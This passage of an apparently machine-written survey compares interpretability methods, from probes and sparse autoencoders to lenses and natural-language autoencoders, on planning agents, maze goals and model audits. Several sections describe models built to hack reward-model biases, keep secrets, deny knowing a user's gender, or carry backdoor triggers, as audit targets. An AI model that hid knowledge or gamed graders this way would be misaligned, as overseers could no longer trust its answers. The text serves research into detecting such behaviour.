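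Ma and Rui tested part of this objection on general text. Their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. At the line break of a couplet, however, the probes predicted a rhyme about eight tokens away fairly well, so the rhyme signal isn't a general property of the activations. But attention could have copied information about the first line's last word to the line break without the model using it there, and this seems to be what happened in most of their models.

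A model's prediction of a later word counts as a plan when the model uses it to choose the words leading up to it. There is good evidence for short plans, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow. The evidence that models compose whole lines towards a chosen ending comes mainly from studies of Claude.

### Repeat or switch

Some plans are rules for choosing an action, such as "do the same as last time". Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single letter. After a happy outcome, the J-lens gave *repeat* and *continuation*, and the model chose A. After a sad one, the J-lens gave *switch* and *change*, and the model chose B.

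The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strong in the readout. The researchers then swapped the strategy directions between the two prompts. After the swap, the happy model chose B and the sad one chose A, so a general bias towards one letter does not explain the result.

The strategy is more abstract than a planned rhyme because the model never writes it. The model must also combine the strategy with its previous choice to get a letter. One could test this by applying the same swap to a history that ends with B, where inserting *switch* should produce A. The experiment provides less evidence about planning over time, because the strategy determines only one action. Both strategies also have common names, which the prompt supplied.

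### Plans in a box-pushing game

Agents that output only moves are a cleaner test because their plans can't be forecasts of likely text. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The researchers trained one probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the labels came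 from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network must have computed much of this information. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the agent uses these paths, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the network by adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the trained probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length.

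| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. Some random vectors worked much better than others, so their averages are imprecise, but the trained probes did better in every comparison.

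Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on much harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's reading to a chosen value α:

*h* → *h* + *p* max(0, α − *p · h*) / ‖*p*‖²

For example, if *p* = (3, 4) and *h* = (1, 0), the reading is 3. To raise it to 28, we add 25/25 = 1 times *p* to *h*, which gives (4, 4). Interventions on box directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% when success in any of the three alternative directions counted. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7% and 21%, although that probe was also fairly accurate.

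When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. This suggests that the edits changed the network's plan but not its goal of getting the boxes onto the targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) were later able to read the plan without probes. They found individual "path channels", each holding one number per square, that were active wherever a box or the agent would later move in a particular direction. Removing the stored information from 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing it from only 37 path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

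The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can form. Stronger paths also suppress weaker, conflicting ones. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

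It is less clear whether the network searches by comparing complete plans. Bush and colleagues saw it abandon poor routes and said the process resembled a search from both ends. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. Both results could be explained if the network extends and prunes paths without comparing complete plans.

The Sokoban work shows that researchers can find a plan, change it and explain how the network built it without using words. But they had a large advantage because every plan in the game consists of moves on known squares. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a plan such as gaining a user's trust.

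### A goal in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a goal that nobody had intended. During training, the network had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

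Eleven of the 128 channels halfway through the maze-solving network were active at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, then checked which move the network preferred at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

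Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they may be closer to beliefs about where the cheese is. Editing them changed where the network went, just as a false belief about the cheese's location would. Changing the goal itself would mean making the network seek something other than cheese. The distinction also matters for language models, where changing what a model believes about its graders could alter its behaviour without changing its goal.

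### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text drawing of a maze and chose one move at a time. A small neural network trained on the model's activations classified about 70% of the squares correctly and typically placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A linear probe did much worse, with 39% accuracy on one maze size compared with 76% for the network.

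Another decoder predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because moves in a maze often repeat. A better one would be to predict that the model keeps going in the same direction.

The interventions were less successful. The researchers replaced activations with those from mazes where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing them at a single layer, at the positions the probes had used, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at all layers together, on either the maze tokens or the token just before the move. These preliminary experiments show that a goal location and a rough plan can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses them in that form.

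### Goals that nobody planted

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking for goals inside a network is a mistake, because many different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. The paper supports this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. A separate classifier, given a network's weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned.

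The argument is a good reason not to expect every goal to have its own direction. But the experiment is weak evidence about the agents above, because its networks only sorted points into classes, which doesn't require representing a target or a route. The Sokoban and maze results also come from activations, which show what a network computes in a particular situation.

A more serious concern is that planted goals may be unusually easy to find. The reward-hacking model was trained on documents about cheating before it learned to cheat, so it had already learned words for what it would do. Goals learned from rewards alone may have no such description. Arghal and colleagues saw a possible example when their model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model may never have represented this tendency as a statement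 such as "collect keys".

Researchers could test the concern by repeating the reward-hacking experiment without the documents and checking whether *fake* and *secretly* still appear. The maze network gives some reason to expect difficulty. Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese, the intended goal, by moving it around. They could not compare mazes with and without the corner, the unintended goal, because every maze has one, so their evidence for that goal comes from the network's behaviour rather than from channels they identified.

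## Comparing the methods on the same task

Researchers who plant a goal in a model know the right answer, so they can test several tools on the same target and count how often each succeeds. However, planted goals may be unusually easy to find. Few studies have compared tools this way, and in nearly all of them the target was something people could already name.

### An audit with different tools

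Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, using the model trained to please biased graders. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the model, read NLA descriptions, inspect SAE features or search the training data. The audit succeeded only if the agent's report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough.

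According to Anthropic, agents with NLAs but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without NLAs won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They led agents to features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to the shared cause. NLAs helped mainly by connecting a habit to its cause, and did not help agents find many more habits.

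No single token means "reward-model bias", but the concept is easy to put into words, and the grader checked for a description like it. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text that did not include the documents about biases, so the SAE was unlikely to learn a feature for them. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already reflected those documents. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the audited model's own data.

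The NLA's verbalizer might therefore have supplied the phrase from memory instead of reading it from the activation. However, an NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models, while one trained on activations from just before the midpoint mentioned both. If both NLAs started from the same weights, memory alone doesn't explain the difference. Giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary model answering the same recipe question would directly test whether the phrase came from memory.

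When agents could search only the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data. An auditor who has the documents and can guess the right words may not need to look inside the model.

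### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares token readouts with SAE features on three kinds of secret. One group of models gives hints about a secret word (*gold*, *moon* or *flag*) without writing it. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that most people can't read, without revealing the instruction. A third kind of model answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The secret words and *female* are common enough that each probably has its own token. An instruction takes a phrase to express, although the word *Polish* alone would nearly reveal "reply in Polish".

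A smaller model acted as the auditor. It received one exchange and one tool's output, then guessed the secret. To choose which SAE features to show it, the researchers scored each feature *f* as

score(*f*) = average activation × log(1 / *d_f*)

where *d_f* is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 4 that is active half the time scores 2.8. One with an average of 1 that is active one time in 10,000 scores 9.2, so rare features rank higher.

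On ordinary prompts, the token readouts and the SAE features helped the auditor in most settings. The same readouts from the original model did not help, except a little with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. Tokens helped more than SAE descriptions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that this is because tokens are more direct evidence for specific secrets like these, while feature descriptions are broader and vary in quality.

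When someone asked for the secret directly, reading the activations still helped uncover gender and the encoded instruction, but almost no method uncovered the secret word. A model can refuse to reveal a word without first retrieving it, in which case the activations don't contain the word. For gender, comparing activations with token embeddings sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the auditor.

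Methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs did best overall, with success rates above 90% on gender and the encoded instruction. An earlier draft of the study overstated how well the internal methods worked, because the word and gender models had been trained on little besides their secrets, which left traces throughout their activations. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

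### Concepts with labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes and SAEs on a much more varied set of targets. They collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Many of these properties have no one-token name, but that made no difference because the score depended only on the labels.

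Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The test was whether these probes would help a researcher who already had five kinds of ordinary probe. For each dataset, the probe that scored best on validation data was then scored on test data. The SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the ordinary ones slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't help when examples were scarce or unbalanced either.

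The result also depended on the baseline used for comparison. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

SAE features also transferred poorly. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. Another feature detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an investigator searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

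In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that such tasks test SAEs on the wrong kind of problem. A probe trained on the full activation has at least as much information as one trained on an SAE's features, so SAEs start at a disadvantage whenever the researcher already knows the concept. They are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict clicks.

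Some results from Kantamneni and colleagues fit this argument. One SAE feature repeatedly marked sentences as ungrammatical when a standard dataset labelled them correct, and many of them were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier based on this feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe, presumably because a classifier with only one feature has little capacity to learn labelling errors. But the ordinary probe had also flagged suspicious sentences, so the researchers could have found the problem without an SAE.

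The argument by Peng and colleagues doesn't settle the question for non-lexical concepts. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, and their example is surprise, a familiar concept. They also define concepts by natural-language descriptions. In the audit above, the root cause was unknown in their sense, but the SAEs still failed to reveal it because a dictionary can list only the concepts it has learned.

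### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting and steering. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features and had a language model write examples of each. They then tested two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

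score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an otherwise perfect answer that leaves out the concept scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
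| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the problem in detection. The dictionary usually contained a feature that detected the concept well, but the concept's label was often on a different feature. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, though. The linear probe was also excellent at detection and very poor at steering.

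In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) disputed the steering result. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched features to tags such as "baseball" by comparing the posts that activated each feature with the posts that had the tag. They also required some sign that the feature affects the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but scored below prompting.

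Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength more carefully than *AxBench* did, trying 20 strengths with 20 responses each for every feature. They say the benchmark used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues, who wrote *AxBench*, describe choosing it separately for each concept. The real difference may therefore mostly be the larger number of responses.

The choice of targets probably matters more. *AxBench* starts with a concept and then looks for an SAE feature to match it, while the reply uses tags that some feature already matched well. Prompting also scored higher on these tags, which suggests that they were easier, but the LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts. The reply therefore gives good evidence that well-labelled features can steer a model, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

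Nearly all the targets in both studies have names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels lean towards token-level concepts and miss more abstract ones, and forum tags are names by design. Named targets help prompting most, because prompting works by stating the concept. If nobody can state the concept, an investigator can at best put examples in the prompt. The more relevant comparison is then between the difference of means and SAE features, both of which scored far below prompting in *AxBench*.

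### Reading image tokens

Interpretability researchers can use images to study content that was never text. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches, converts each patch into a vector and feeds the vectors to a language model in place of token embeddings. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tried to describe these vectors in words for 15 such models.

The comparison covers the logit lens and two other methods, EmbeddingLens and LatentLens. EmbeddingLens finds the vocabulary tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the activation. LatentLens also uses cosine similarity, but compares the activation with activations from real sentences. To collect these, the researchers ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored activations from eight layers, with up to 20 contexts for each vocabulary token. To interpret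 an image token, LatentLens finds the stored activations closest to the token's own and returns the words and sentences that produced them.

The stored contexts help because words have several meanings. The input embedding of "stories" is the same whether the word refers to tales or floors, but its activation in "building with many stories" reflects the second meaning. Image tokens at the input layer were often closest to text activations from layers 8 to 16, where the language model has already processed the context, so input embeddings are a poor match for them. Because the method keeps the whole sentence, it can also return "belfry" even when the tokenizer splits the word into *b*, *elf* and *ry*.

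A language model labelled an image token interpretable if any of the token's five best matches described the patch, something conceptually related to it or something elsewhere in the picture. On average across models and layers, 68% of image tokens were labelled interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. The labels agreed fairly well with human judgements on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68).

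The judge received only the matching words, because full sentences had distracted it. The higher score therefore comes from comparing activations with better reference points, not from longer descriptions. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33% to 35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The logit lens did much better in the late layers of some models, where it reached 60% to 80%.

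These results show that an activation can have a readable meaning even if it didn't come from text and doesn't resemble any token's embedding. They are less informative about content that has no name, because the judge could accept only words and the reference sentences were picture captions, which were likely to mention common objects. LatentLens also returns a nearest neighbour even when nothing in the captions fits. A useful baseline would be how often the judge accepts words retrieved for a different picture. Krojer and colleagues do not establish whether the content they read affects the models' answers.

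### Why benchmarks favour concepts with names

Most benchmarks score methods against answer keys made of words. The correct answer was a particular explanation in the audit and a word or phrase in the secret-keeping study. The judges in *AxBench* and *LatentLens* compared text with text or with a picture. The comparison of lenses on Claude used mostly one-token answers, and the template lens showed an advantage only when the researchers tried longer names.

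Methods that output words have an advantage on such tasks. The grader might accept a familiar but misleading word from a lens. If an NLA wrote a good paragraph about a concept that has no name, the grader would have nothing to compare it with. The 113 labelled datasets largely avoid this problem because methods are scored on how well they sort texts. But someone had to understand each property well enough to label it, and a method gets no credit for finding a property that nobody suspected.

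These studies therefore don't yet show that NLAs work better than SAEs, or tokens better than features, for non-lexical concepts. SAEs might do relatively better if the methods weren't judged on the names they give concepts, since a reader can learn from the texts that activate a feature without accepting its label. They might also do worse, since SAE dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts.

### A fair test

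A fairer test needs a concept that researchers can define exactly but that has no ordinary name. They could choose eight properties of a customer's message, such as its length and whether it mentions a weekday, and give each a random weight. They would train a model to list two products in one order when the weighted sum is positive and in the reverse order when it is negative. They should teach the rule only by rewarding the right order, without any documents that describe it, and include plenty of unrelated data in the training.

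The same researchers would train a second model in the same way, but with a rule that is easy to name, such as whether the message is about sport. They would then test each method on a named concept and an unnamed one that are equally common and have the same effect on behaviour.

To score the methods, readers would sort new messages into the two groups using the lens's list of tokens, the SAE's set of texts or the NLA's description. Suppose readers using the lens sort 90% of messages correctly for the sport rule and 55% for the unnamed rule, while readers using the SAE's texts sort 80% and 75% correctly. An ordinary benchmark would include only the sport rule, so the lens would score higher. The fuller test would show that accuracy on the unnamed rule is 35 percentage points lower with the lens but only 5 points lower with the SAE.

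Probes need labelled messages, so researchers should compare them only with other methods that receive labels. For all methods, a control group should work with output from the model before training, as in the secret-keeping study. This shows whether readers could succeed just by spotting patterns in the messages themselves. Where a method supplies a direction, the researchers should also push the model along it and check whether the order of the products reverses, which they can do without putting the concept into words.

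The model might never combine the eight properties into one representation, in which case no method could find a unit for the rule. Researchers would first have to test whether this combined representation exists, for example by swapping activations between messages that satisfy the rule for different reasons. An arbitrary rule may also differ from a suspicion or a plan, which a model forms because it is useful in many situations.

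Backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, could provide another test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when mechanistic methods can detect it. If so, NLAs could miss a trigger that a probe or an SAE would find. Chess is another possibility, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) already applies SAEs to it. But a test on a network that outputs only moves would leave out lenses and NLAs, which need a language model.

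### Choosing and checking a method

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability methods into those that locate something in a model and those that change it. An investigator usually needs both. The checks below mostly address errors in finding or describing the concept, so steering or ablation should still follow.

| Method | What it needs | What it can express | Typical error | Check to pair it with |
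|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens or J-lens | Access to the model; some text for the J-lens | Single tokens | Fragments, or no sign of a concept that is present | A probe on texts with and without the concept |
| Template or oracle lens | Example passages; much more compute for the oracle lens | Listed words, or short phrases | A guess at the coming text | Swapping in another concept |
| LatentLens | Stored activations from a suitable set of sentences | Words in context | A nearest match when nothing fits | Matches for unrelated inputs |
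| Probe | Labelled examples | One concept chosen in advance | Detecting the topic or format instead | New topics, formats and settings |
| SAE feature or neuron | A trained dictionary, or the model's own neurons | Concepts common in the texts studied | A wrong or overly broad label | New texts, including translations |
| Activation oracle | A trained decoder and a question | Answers in sentences | An answer suggested by the question | Rewording the question |
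| NLA | Two further trained models | Whole paragraphs | False details | Repetition across tokens, then a probe |
| New word | Example answers and some training | Whatever the answers have in common | Learning the behaviour but not the model's concept | Comparing its activations with the original direction |
| Teaching by examples | Sorted examples and willing learners | Concepts that nobody can state | Learning a different pattern | A control group with unrelated examples |
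| Steering, ablation or swaps | A direction to change | An effect on behaviour, without a description | General damage mistaken for a specific effect | The same change along a similar concept's direction |
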